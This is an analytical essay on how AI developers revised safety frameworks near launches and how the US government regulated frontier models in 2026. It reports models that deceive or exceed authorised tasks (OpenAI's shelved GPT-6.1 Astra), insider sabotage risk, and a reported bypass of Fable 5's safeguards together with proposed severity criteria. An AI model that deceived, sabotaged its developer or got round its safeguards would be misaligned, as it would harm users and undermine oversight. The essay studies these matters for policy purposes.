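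Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two dangers that called for ASL-3. For weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using an unfiltered model, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to make that possible. It thought the few employees able to steal the weights would add little to the risk. For automated research, it worried that a model might sabotage the company from inside, which generally doesn't require anyone to steal the model.

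Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed the day after Claude Opus 4 launched. He argued that as models become more valuable, someone might steal one for other reasons, and it could then spread to people who want weapons. A stolen model that could do entry-level research might also speed up a less careful developer. And ASL-3 security has to be adequate for much more capable models than the first one that needs it, because it has to last until a model reaches the next threshold.

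His most practical objection was that a company that doesn't defend against employees with privileged access is also less protected against anyone who steals their logins. The revised standard still covered criminal hackers, but they often get in by taking over an employee's account. He also pointed out that people outside the company didn't know how many employees had such access.

Anthropic's argument about weapons is reasonable for a lone dishonest employee, but it doesn't address stolen logins. Its argument about automated research is weaker, because a company can face sabotage and theft at the same time. Neither argument relied on a new test result or attack, so Anthropic could have made both in October 2024, when it last rewrote the standard. As with the dropped ASL-4 promise, the innocent explanation is that the company noticed the fault only when it first had to meet the standard.

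### Did Anthropic meet the old wording?

Greenblatt's larger worry was that Anthropic had broken its own policy before changing it. The policy required ASL-3 safeguards once the company could no longer show that a model was comfortably below the threshold. If Anthropic reached that point with Opus 4 before 14 May, and its security met the new wording but not the old, the company would have been out of compliance until the change.

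In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it had "proactively decided" to apply the safeguards without having determined that Opus 4 needed them. But it also acknowledged that its policy requires the safeguards whenever it hasn't yet ruled out the danger.

If Anthropic's security fell short of the required standard, the policy let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network, and share the plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic may have done this, or its security may have met the old wording all along. It had more than 100 security controls at launch, including one that requires two people to authorise access to the weights, which would hinder a lone insider. Another limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model's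 weights took up two terabytes and the limit were one megabyte per second, copying them out would take about 23 days, even for an insider. However, Anthropic called this control preliminary and said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic could have made that admission whether it fell short of the old wording or met it and wanted to do better. To tell which, an outsider would need to know when Anthropic decided that Opus 4 required ASL-3 and how well its security met the standard under each wording.

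Greenblatt did not think the stakes were very high yet. He thought a temporary lapse in security for Opus 4 would not matter much. He also rated most other companies' policies lower. One reader replied that people often understand a risk better as a decision approaches, so an unbiased developer will sometimes lower a standard late. Greenblatt agreed that a reasonable company might occasionally do this, but he thought a late weakening should count against a company by default, because outsiders have no time to understand the change and respond.

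### A new threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic has one threshold for models that could help a novice make a known chemical or biological weapon, and another for models that could help a skilled team develop a new one. It rewrote the threshold for new weapons on 26 May 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 came out two days later, and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June.

| | Before 26 May 2026 | From 26 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
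| Help from the model | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and using it | Replacing expertise that would otherwise mean recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| Who receives it | For example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts | For example, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| How much of the work | Making or obtaining the weapon, and using it | Everything from designing and testing the agent to spreading it |
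| Scale of possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Saving an expert team a year of work could have counted under the old wording, but under the new wording it counts only if the team could manage without the rare specialist.

In the system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic called the change to its threshold a clarification of what it had always meant. It argued that its past reasons for finding a model below the old threshold would also show that the model was below the new one. But that would be equally true if Anthropic had loosened the standard. A model that scores 55, for example, is below a threshold of 60 and also below a threshold of 70. The change would only affect the result for a model that scores between the two thresholds, such as 65.

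Mowshowitz objected in *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* (2026) that the new threshold is strictly harder to cross, and that Anthropic had used a more accurate word, "revises", in the policy's change log. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* also describes the change as a revision that raises the threshold. Mowshowitz also doubts the reasoning behind the new wording. He thinks a well-funded state might succeed with a group of second-tier virologists, and that a lack of star scientists is only one of many barriers.

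"Strictly" is a slight overstatement, because Anthropic also lowered the scale of harm required to cross the threshold. A model that could replace a specialist in making a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 would cross the new threshold but not the old one. Still, the change in the kind of help required probably matters more, since a model is likely to speed up experts well before it can replace them.

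Anthropic's past policies are better evidence for its description than the argument it gave. In 2025, more than a year before Fable 5, it defined its nearest equivalent threshold, CBRN-4, as raising a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state weapons programme. That is close to the idea of replacing a world-leading specialist. But the 2025 threshold also listed "substantially accelerating existing processes" as an example of dangerous help, whereas acceleration alone is not enough under the May 2026 wording.

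The change made little difference to Opus 4.8. Anthropic ran only automated biology tests on it, because an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, was more capable overall and had not crossed the threshold. *Construct validity* questions whether that was enough after the threshold had changed. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview to be below the old threshold because of its weak open-ended reasoning and poor strategic judgement, which are reasons to doubt that it crosses the threshold under either wording. The result would not have carried over if the only reason had been that the possible harm was too small.

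### Would Fable 5 have crossed the old threshold?

Anthropic offers the same model to the public as Fable 5 and, with fewer safeguards, to vetted partners as Mythos 5. In its *System Card* (2026) for both, Anthropic found that the model fell short of the new threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also thought the model could probably speed up expert teams developing new biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success.

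Those findings come very close to meeting the old threshold, which a model crossed if it could significantly help threat actors such as expert-backed teams. But the old wording also required harm far greater than that of COVID-19, and the findings on expert teams don't specify a scale. Its example was a moderately resourced team, not a well-resourced one. A model can also speed up a project without enabling a team to finish it. In one trial, five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic attack, and reviewers who tested the plans found critical gaps in every one. The old wording would have made the decision harder and might well have reversed it, but the published evidence doesn't prove that it would have.

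The strongest evidence of danger came from an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three teams had plant disease specialists and three had generalists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, so the model may have made up for their missing expertise, but six teams are too few to show this reliably. If all six were equally good, two generalist teams would take the top two places by chance one time in five. This would happen somewhat less often if the specialists kept a modest advantage, so the result barely distinguishes a small advantage from none.

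Anthropic put more weight on the model's weaknesses. The model rarely came up with ideas that reviewers considered new, and it sometimes carried out plans after noticing flaws in them. But Anthropic thought the model was close to the threshold and might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

Anthropic ran the crop disease exercise on the finished model. Its other human trials mostly used an earlier version and involved several groups of outside experts, so some had probably begun before 26 May. If so, Anthropic changed the threshold during testing. But it may not have had any results that mattered by then, and a change like this takes time to draft and approve.

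The verdict affected the launch less than one might expect. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would not have had to delay the launch, but it would have had to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. The new filters largely met the first of these requirements.

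Crossing the threshold would, however, have made one shortfall more visible. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect the weights of models above this threshold even against well-resourced thieves. It admitted that a determined state could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. The new wording may therefore have spared the company some embarrassment, but it doesn't seem to have let it avoid any costly safeguard.

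Mowshowitz had hoped Anthropic would say explicitly if Opus 4.8 crossed the old threshold but not the new one, though he didn't think it did. The question was much more pressing for Fable 5, but Anthropic applied only the new wording in its conclusions on that model's biological risk. Anthropic later judged, again with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of the threshold.

### When a new reading replaces an amendment

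In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as having "High" cyber ability under its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model, and that OpenAI had released it without them. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its operators or sabotaging their work. Fortune reported that OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. The Midas Project also accused OpenAI of breaking California's new law, which the company denied.

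When a developer adds a condition for when a safety requirement applies, it can only loosen the requirement. Suppose a framework requires a safeguard for every model with advanced hacking skills, and the developer later explains that it meant models with both hacking skills and autonomy. If ten of its future models have the skills but only four also have autonomy, this reading exempts the other six. An amendment would have the same effect, but someone would have to approve and date it, and outsiders could compare the old and new texts. The developer can reinterpret the requirement after the model is finished, without approval, a date or a revised text.

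Ambiguity isn't evidence of bad faith, because nobody can foresee every case when writing a rule, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first test of this part of the framework. But someone has to bear the consequences of unclear wording. In contract disputes, courts often read an unclear term against the party that wrote it, since that party could have been clearer. A court considering a fine might still accept OpenAI's reading because the company lacked fair notice of the stricter one, but a customer deciding how much to trust the framework could reasonably hold OpenAI to the stricter reading.

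Where the text of Anthropic's 2025 policy was unintentionally ambiguous, the company let its own Responsible Scaling Officer or chief executive decide what it meant, and would try to clarify the wording in the next update. Anthropic had disclosed a minor case of such ambiguity in October 2024. It had replaced the autonomy tests named in its policy without amending the policy, although one reading of the text required an amendment. It believed the new tests were stronger, and it removed the ambiguity in the next version. It also disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and the new version doubled the time allowed between rounds.

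Both episodes were minor, and Anthropic disclosed them voluntarily. But each time, the company departed from the text, or from one reading of it, and then changed the text to fit what it had done. A safer rule would be to follow the stricter reading until an amendment takes effect. Under that rule, Heron's developer would either add the disputed safeguard before launch or openly ask its board to drop the requirement.

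### The model OpenAI shelved

Developers have loosened some rules, but they also sometimes hold back a model that falls short of their standards. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

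It isn't clear from these accounts whether OpenAI had written the standards down before it tested the model. If it had set a limit on deception in advance and the model exceeded it, the case supports setting standards early, because OpenAI kept to the limit even with a launch planned for the following month. If executives decided the results were unacceptable only after seeing them, the case supports leaving room for judgement. OpenAI said in November that stricter requirements were slowing its releases, so it may also have been tightening its standards at the time.

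Convenience alone can't explain why OpenAI gave up a planned launch. But a model that exceeds its authority is a poor product, so the company had commercial reasons to hold it back. It also had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, ready by November. A harder test of a developer's standards would be a model that customers want and that endangers only other people.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview comes closer to that. In April 2026 the company limited the model to selected partners, largely because of its skill at cyberattacks, although its policy did not require this. Anthropic handles cyber risk entirely outside the policy, which Mowshowitz calls "more than a little nuts". The decision shows that a developer can be stricter than its written standards, but the public could not have relied on it beforehand because Anthropic had never promised to act that way.

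### The record across developers

Other developers' changes are harder to assess because outsiders know less about the reasons for them. OpenAI published a new version of its framework on 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under the framework and said it would handle that risk through other policies. Google DeepMind published the second version of its framework on 4 February 2025, the day before it released an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Pro. That revision mostly added requirements, including recommended security levels for dangerous abilities.

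xAI, the developer of Grok, published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline, released Grok 4 on 9 July and published the framework on 20 August. One of the limits in it was that a model should be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. xAI didn't need to loosen a finished standard before launching Grok 4, because it hadn't finished one. No comparable late change by Meta has come to light, but that may only mean that outsiders have had too little information to spot one.

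In the table below, the last column gives the approver named in the developer's own procedure, where one is known.

| Date | Change | Direction | Days to next release | Stated reason | Approved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind's second framework | Mostly tighter | 1 (Gemini 2.0 Pro, experimental) | Lessons since the first version | Not known |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion in its framework | Looser | 1 (o3) | Other policies cover it | OpenAI's leadership |
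| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic excludes more insiders from ASL-3 | Looser | 8 (Opus 4) | Theft by insiders adds little to the relevant risks | Board, consulting the Trust |
| February 2026 | OpenAI reads its misalignment requirement narrowly | Looser in effect | 0 (GPT-5.3-Codex) | Ambiguous wording | No amendment |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its policy | Mostly looser | 42 (Mythos Preview, limited access) | Unclear thresholds, slow governments and safeguards one company can't build | Board, consulting the Trust |
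| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic redefines its automated research threshold | Mixed | 5 (Mythos Preview, limited access) | Readers found the wording unclear | Board, consulting the Trust |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic gives the Trust more power over outside reviews | Tighter | 29 (Opus 4.8) | None in the change log | Board, consulting the Trust |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic redefines its novel weapons threshold | Mostly looser | 2 (Opus 4.8), 14 (Fable 5) | To match the danger better | Board, consulting the Trust |

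A short gap between a policy change and a launch is weaker evidence of convenience than it seems, because launches have become so frequent. By mid-2026 Anthropic was releasing a model about every 45 days, by Mowshowitz's estimate. At that rate, a change made on a random day would fall in the two weeks before a launch 31 per cent of the time. Two of Anthropic's four changes from 2026 in the table fell in that window, and if all four dates were random, two or more would fall there about 37 per cent of the time. The insider change came in the last eight days of an 87-day period without a major release, and a random day in that period had only a 9 per cent chance of falling so late. But staff preparing for a launch have the most reason to reread the policy, so even an honest revision is more likely at that time.

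The direction of the changes is somewhat more informative. Excluding the mixed case, five of the seven changes mainly loosened a standard. If each change were equally likely to loosen or tighten a standard, five or more would loosen one 23 per cent of the time, so this is weak evidence of a tendency to loosen. It is weaker still because critics look for loosened rules and seldom write about tightened ones, and because the public may never learn about a model that a company quietly holds back.

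The record shows that OpenAI and Anthropic have each loosened standards close to a launch, and neither cited a new test result among its reasons. It can't show how often convenience was the real reason. It also makes the more open companies look worse, because a company that keeps its standards private could change them without appearing in the table. Anthropic has the most entries partly because it dates and explains its changes.

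## What happens when a government sets the standard after release?

OpenAI and Anthropic were changing their own rules, but a government can also change what a developer has to do. The US government did so in June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. President Trump had signed an order on 2 June that was meant to let officials examine such models before release, but the agencies had not yet worked out how.

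### The June order

The order grew out of worries about hacking. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. An early draft of the order would have made vetting compulsory. In a summary of the order, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) said such AI models can find unknown vulnerabilities, write working exploits and run complex operations "with minimal human input".

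Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House invited leading AI executives to a signing in late May, then abruptly postponed it. Trump said he didn't want the government to slow down innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The text he signed on 2 June was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on 22 May, according to Pompilio (2026) in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, found two notable differences. The signed order gave the government access for up to 30 days instead of 90, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and it added the commerce secretary to the officials to be consulted.

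The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of cyber abilities and decide what level makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic espionage, makes that decision. In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, and can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

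The benchmark covers only cyber ability. Heron could fail its biology test badly and still fall outside the order.

The 30 days also count back from the release to partners, not from the public launch. If Heron's developer planned to release it to partners on 1 June and to the public on 1 July, officials could have it from 2 May, 60 days before the public launch. That would be enough time to add a modest safeguard, but probably not to rebuild the security around the model's weights.

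The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a licensing requirement. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that a developer that stays out could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming a trusted partner.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model, which a small group of partners use to find and fix security flaws. Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about it, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

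On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models, effective immediately. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners. He let a list of American organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, so until then the company may have had to work on the problem without some of its staff. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models. The next day Anthropic restored Fable 5, which had been public for three days before it was withdrawn for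 nineteen.

The government's choice of law surprised people. Ten days earlier the president had disclaimed any licensing requirement for new models, but now Anthropic needed a licence to let a Canadian use one. This was technically consistent, because the disclaimer covered only one section of the president's order and another section preserved the agencies' existing powers. Still, even a developer that had read the order carefully would not have expected to need a licence.

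Reddie doubts that export controls suit the problem. Congress and the agencies designed them for goods, software and technical information that cross a border, but Fable 5 stayed on servers while people sent it requests. The government had to treat access to the model as an export, and Reddie thinks it is debatable whether existing law clearly supports that.

### How serious was the bypass?

Officials had good reason to take Amazon's report seriously. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If Fable 5's safeguards had failed completely, anyone with an account could have used those abilities. According to Reddie, the administration feared the bypass might let criminals use the model for cyberattacks.

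Anthropic argues that the bypass exposed no special capability. Amazon reported that Fable 5 had identified some software vulnerabilities and written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code. Anthropic describes the work as routine defence that Fable 5 normally blocks only because its filters include a wide safety margin.

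Anthropic ran this comparison while its main product was offline, so it had a strong interest in the result. But it named the models, three of them from other companies, and Amazon and the government could repeat the test. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the repair, and Anthropic says they agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

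The comparison with weaker models is better evidence about Amazon's examples than about the method behind them. A method that bypasses a safeguard where little harm is possible may also bypass other safeguards. To rule that out, testers would have to try the method on tasks that only Mythos 5 can do. Anthropic says the method gave access to just one kind of borderline behaviour. If that is true, it is more reassuring than the comparison.

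The baseline for judging a model's danger also varies. OpenAI and Anthropic measure some dangers against the tools available in a past year, but in June Anthropic compared Fable 5 with models on sale that month. Comparing a model with its current rivals makes sense when deciding whether to shut it down, because a shutdown prevents little if attackers can use something else. But if every developer reasons this way, nobody measures how much more attackers can do in total.

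### The repair and its price

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. It stops the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic has not said how much more often.

Suppose, for example, that Heron handles 10 million coding requests a day and 1,000 of them use a bypass. A new filter stops 990 of those but wrongly blocks an extra 0.5 per cent of harmless requests, or about 50,000 a day. That is about 50 harmless requests blocked for every use of the bypass stopped. The filter would be worthwhile if many of the 990 would otherwise have led to serious attacks, but not if the attackers could get the same help free elsewhere.

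In this case, attackers might not have had to go elsewhere. When Fable 5 blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the models it found could identify the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request, the repair seems to have inconvenienced programmers somewhat without doing much to stop attackers. It may still have been worth doing, because knowing about one hole in the filters encourages people to look for a larger one.

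Anthropic also announced four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, with its own staff on hand to help test them.
- It will quickly report serious bypasses and patterns of misuse.
- It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

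Anthropic presents these as an extension of work it was already doing, not as terms that Lutnick set. The only conditions on public record are in his letter of 26 June, which limited Mythos 5 to named organisations. But a company whose newest models are under export controls cannot easily refuse a request for more access, so in this case an offer differs little from a condition.

### Four criteria for a bypass

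No developer can promise that its safeguards are impossible to bypass, as Anthropic said when it launched Fable 5. A government that suspended a model for any bypass at all would suspend every model, so it needs a way to tell which bypasses are serious. In June, neither the industry nor the government had a way to do this.

Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its current proposal scores a bypass on four criteria.

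| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can already do the same | The bypass greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It helps with one narrow task | The same method works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

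By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score low on the first two.

How the four scores are combined will matter as much as the criteria. Suppose testers find two bypasses in Heron and score each criterion from 1 to 5. The first gives people nothing they couldn't get from free tools, but it is easy to use and widely known, so it scores 1, 2, 5 and 5. The second gives experts a large advantage in many kinds of attack, but it takes great skill and only its discoverer knows it, so it scores 5, 4, 1 and 1. Adding the scores gives 13 and 11, and multiplying them gives 50 and 20, so both methods rank the harmless bypass as worse. A rule that first discards anything below 3 on capability gain would drop the harmless bypass and keep the dangerous one. Someone who chose the formula after seeing the scores could therefore rank either bypass as worse.

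Anthropic also wrote these criteria after the event, and the first closely fits its own defence, which is a reason for someone other than the developers to set the cut-offs. The criterion still seems reasonable, since it is hard to imagine a sensible scale that ignored what an attacker gains. So far the proposal links the scores only to how a developer should respond. A government would need its own list of responses. For example, it could commit to ordering a suspension only at the top level and otherwise giving the developer a fixed number of days to repair the flaw.

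### Acting before the tests are in

The best argument for what the government did is that it was reversible. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 back on in a day, but nobody could undo a successful attack on a hospital or a bank. If a regulator had to give 30 days' notice before responding to a bypass, attackers would have those 30 days to exploit it.

That argument weakens as evidence comes in. Suppose each day without Heron does 1 unit of harm in total to its users and developer, while each day that a serious bypass stays open does 20. Suspending Heron is then worthwhile if the bypass has more than a 5 per cent chance of being serious. On the first day, with only a short report, officials might reasonably put the chance at 10 per cent. A few days later, testers find that much weaker models do the same things, and the chance falls to 2 per cent. Because this is below 5 per cent, officials should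 now let the developer switch Heron back on and repair the filter while people use it.

The Fable 5 controls lasted eighteen days, until Anthropic had a new classifier. Testing eight or nine other models on the tasks from one report probably takes much less time. Officials could have responded just as quickly with a suspension that lapsed after, say, five days unless they stated in writing what danger remained. The FDA already has to give written reasons when it withdraws an agreement on a drug trial.

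The lack of notice also meant that Americans lost access to the model. The government had aimed the controls at foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no time to separate the two groups. Two weeks later, Lutnick's list restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations. If the two sides had agreed on such a list before launch, those organisations could have kept using Mythos 5 to look for flaws in their own software.

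A late intervention against one company also raises questions about the government's motive. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the company was fighting in court. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in June that the order could lead to "weaponization against companies that have any sort of conflict with the administration", Tom's Hardware reported. No public evidence shows that this happened with Fable 5. The complaint came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners, and the controls ended within three weeks. But without a standard for what counts as serious, neither Anthropic nor the government could show whether the company had been treated worse than a rival would have been.

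### OpenAI's models and the British testers

TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* relays a claim that OpenAI privately agreed to limit its most advanced models to partners the government had selected. The claim doesn't name a model, but it may include GPT-5.6. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute was testing that model in July. If the claim is right, OpenAI at least learned the government's terms before a release, while the public learned nothing about them.

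Government records give some support to the idea that officials were approving partners that early. A court case has produced a list of 28 messages to AI developers, dated between 25 June and 17 September, that name partners cleared for early access to a covered model (Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026)). The first came five weeks before the agencies finished the framework meant to govern such access. One of the 28 is a letter from the Commerce Department, perhaps Lutnick's to Anthropic.

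By early September OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive", CBS News reported.

The White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American officials had examined them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic didn't give the institute Mythos 5.1, though the institute did test GPT-6 Astra before its release. Wanting to secure American systems first is understandable, but it can reduce testing overall. If two teams each independently find 70 per cent of a model's hidden dangers, together they miss 9 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for one team alone.

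### The framework of 31 July

On Monday 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework on time but would not say what was in it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day officials went through the framework with a group of companies, and attendees described parts of it to reporters.

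According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access. Officials from several agencies run the review together and have encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

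That last request has the advantage that the government tests what the public will get, but any objection will come late. At Anthropic's pace of roughly one model every 45 days, a 30-day review takes up two-thirds of the usual gap between releases. If the developer's own staff can barely use the model during the review, they will also find it harder to fix any problems the reviewers find.

The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download. Nolan points out that this exempts the Chinese models that most worry US officials, though their developers were unlikely to volunteer anyway. Exempting American open models is harder to defend on safety grounds, because a check before release matters more when nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

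### Can a secret threshold give notice?

The order classifies both the benchmark and the threshold, and officials share them with developers only "as appropriate". The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may therefore not know in advance whether a model is covered, and that the public, which can usually comment on federal standards, had no chance to comment on these criteria.

There are decent reasons for some secrecy. Published hacking tasks could leak into training data, and they might show attackers which weaknesses the government knows about. These are reasons to keep the test questions secret, but they are much weaker reasons to hide what kind of ability counts or what happens once a model is covered.

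A developer does get limited notice, since it can ask about a model while still building it. Suppose Heron's developer believes the threshold lies between 40 and 80 on its own cyber test, and it asks about partly trained copies. If each copy scores in the middle of the remaining range, each answer halves that range, so three answers narrow it to 5 points. This assumes that the developer's test ranks models much as the classified one does. Officials also prefer nearly finished models, which leaves little room for such questions, and a small company that they haven't invited may not get to ask any.

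A secret standard better serves the other purpose of an early freeze, which is to stop people from moving the standard once they know the result. When the NSA set the threshold, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the document, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a word. If a company later complained, a judge or a congressional committee could read the document in private and check it against the code. The order requires the agencies to "maintain" the benchmark. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) takes this to mean that they will update it as models improve, so each update would need a new dated code. This would show that officials hadn't lowered the threshold to catch a particular model, but Heron's developer still wouldn't know what to build.

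A secret threshold can bind the government, but only those the government chooses to tell will know what it is. That may be tolerable for a voluntary review. It would be much less tolerable if the Commerce Department began using the same threshold to decide when to restrict a model, because courts expect people to have fair notice of rules that carry penalties.

### Critics who want more oversight and critics who want less

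People who disagree about how strictly to regulate AI have objected to the secrecy in similar terms. Nolan reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, said a rulebook only tech companies have read "doesn't work". She also quoted Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, calling the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to do the job in a way that people can see and question.

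The Cato Institute (2026) accepts that some details of the tests should stay classified. But it objects that when the government clears a model in secret, people worried about safety get no real reassurance, and everyone else can suspect favouritism. They can also suspect favouritism when the government blocks a model, as it did with Fable 5.

A column in Semafor offers a less alarming explanation, that the government has no proper test yet and so isn't hiding one. The column compares the situation to the aeroplanes of the 1920s. The undefined terms in the framework fit this explanation. But if it is right, officials are deciding case by case which models are safe enough, and an unfinished standard gives them more freedom to favour or punish a company than a finished one would.

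Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy (2026) argues that the executive has asserted a new and undisclosed authority over frontier models. On 30 October the government replied that it would release nothing. Bot Mutiny reports that the government had found 30 records totaling 60 pages, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July, which it withheld partly on national security grounds. This is hard to reconcile with the August remark about unclassified material, unless only parts of the framework are sensitive. Officials could then black out those parts, but the government says it can't separate them from the rest.

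### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but Trump called it "morally binding". The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*).

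Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and make sure they don't hack into systems unintentionally. Each also promised that an internal team, then an outside auditor, would check that this monitoring works, and that an independent committee of the board would receive both sets of findings.

The accord gave no dates, so the companies and the administration set deadlines on 3 December, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company must form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held the first meeting of its board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors' work, so a company could hire an auditor on time and wait years for a finding.

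The standards due in January are also the companies' own. The White House calls them "minimum internal standards", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the agreement names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could later become law, but they have set no deadline for agreeing on them.

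| Part of the standard | June order and the framework of 31 July | Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A classified cyber benchmark | Each company's own choice |
| Capability threshold | Decided by the NSA director and classified | None |
| Safeguard requirement | None made public | Minimum standards that each company writes by 31 January 2027 |
| Scope | Closed, state-of-the-art models that pose national security risks, as reported | Six companies |
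| Procedure | Up to 30 days' access before release to partners | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |

The accord therefore settles who the auditors will be well before the minimum standard is set, so for most of January an auditor may be in place with no minimum to apply. That could be useful, because the auditor could record what each company knew when it wrote its standards. The published terms don't require such a record, however, and a company planning to release a model in February will probably have some of that model's test results by the time it decides what the minimum should be.

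## How laws set and move their thresholds and deadlines

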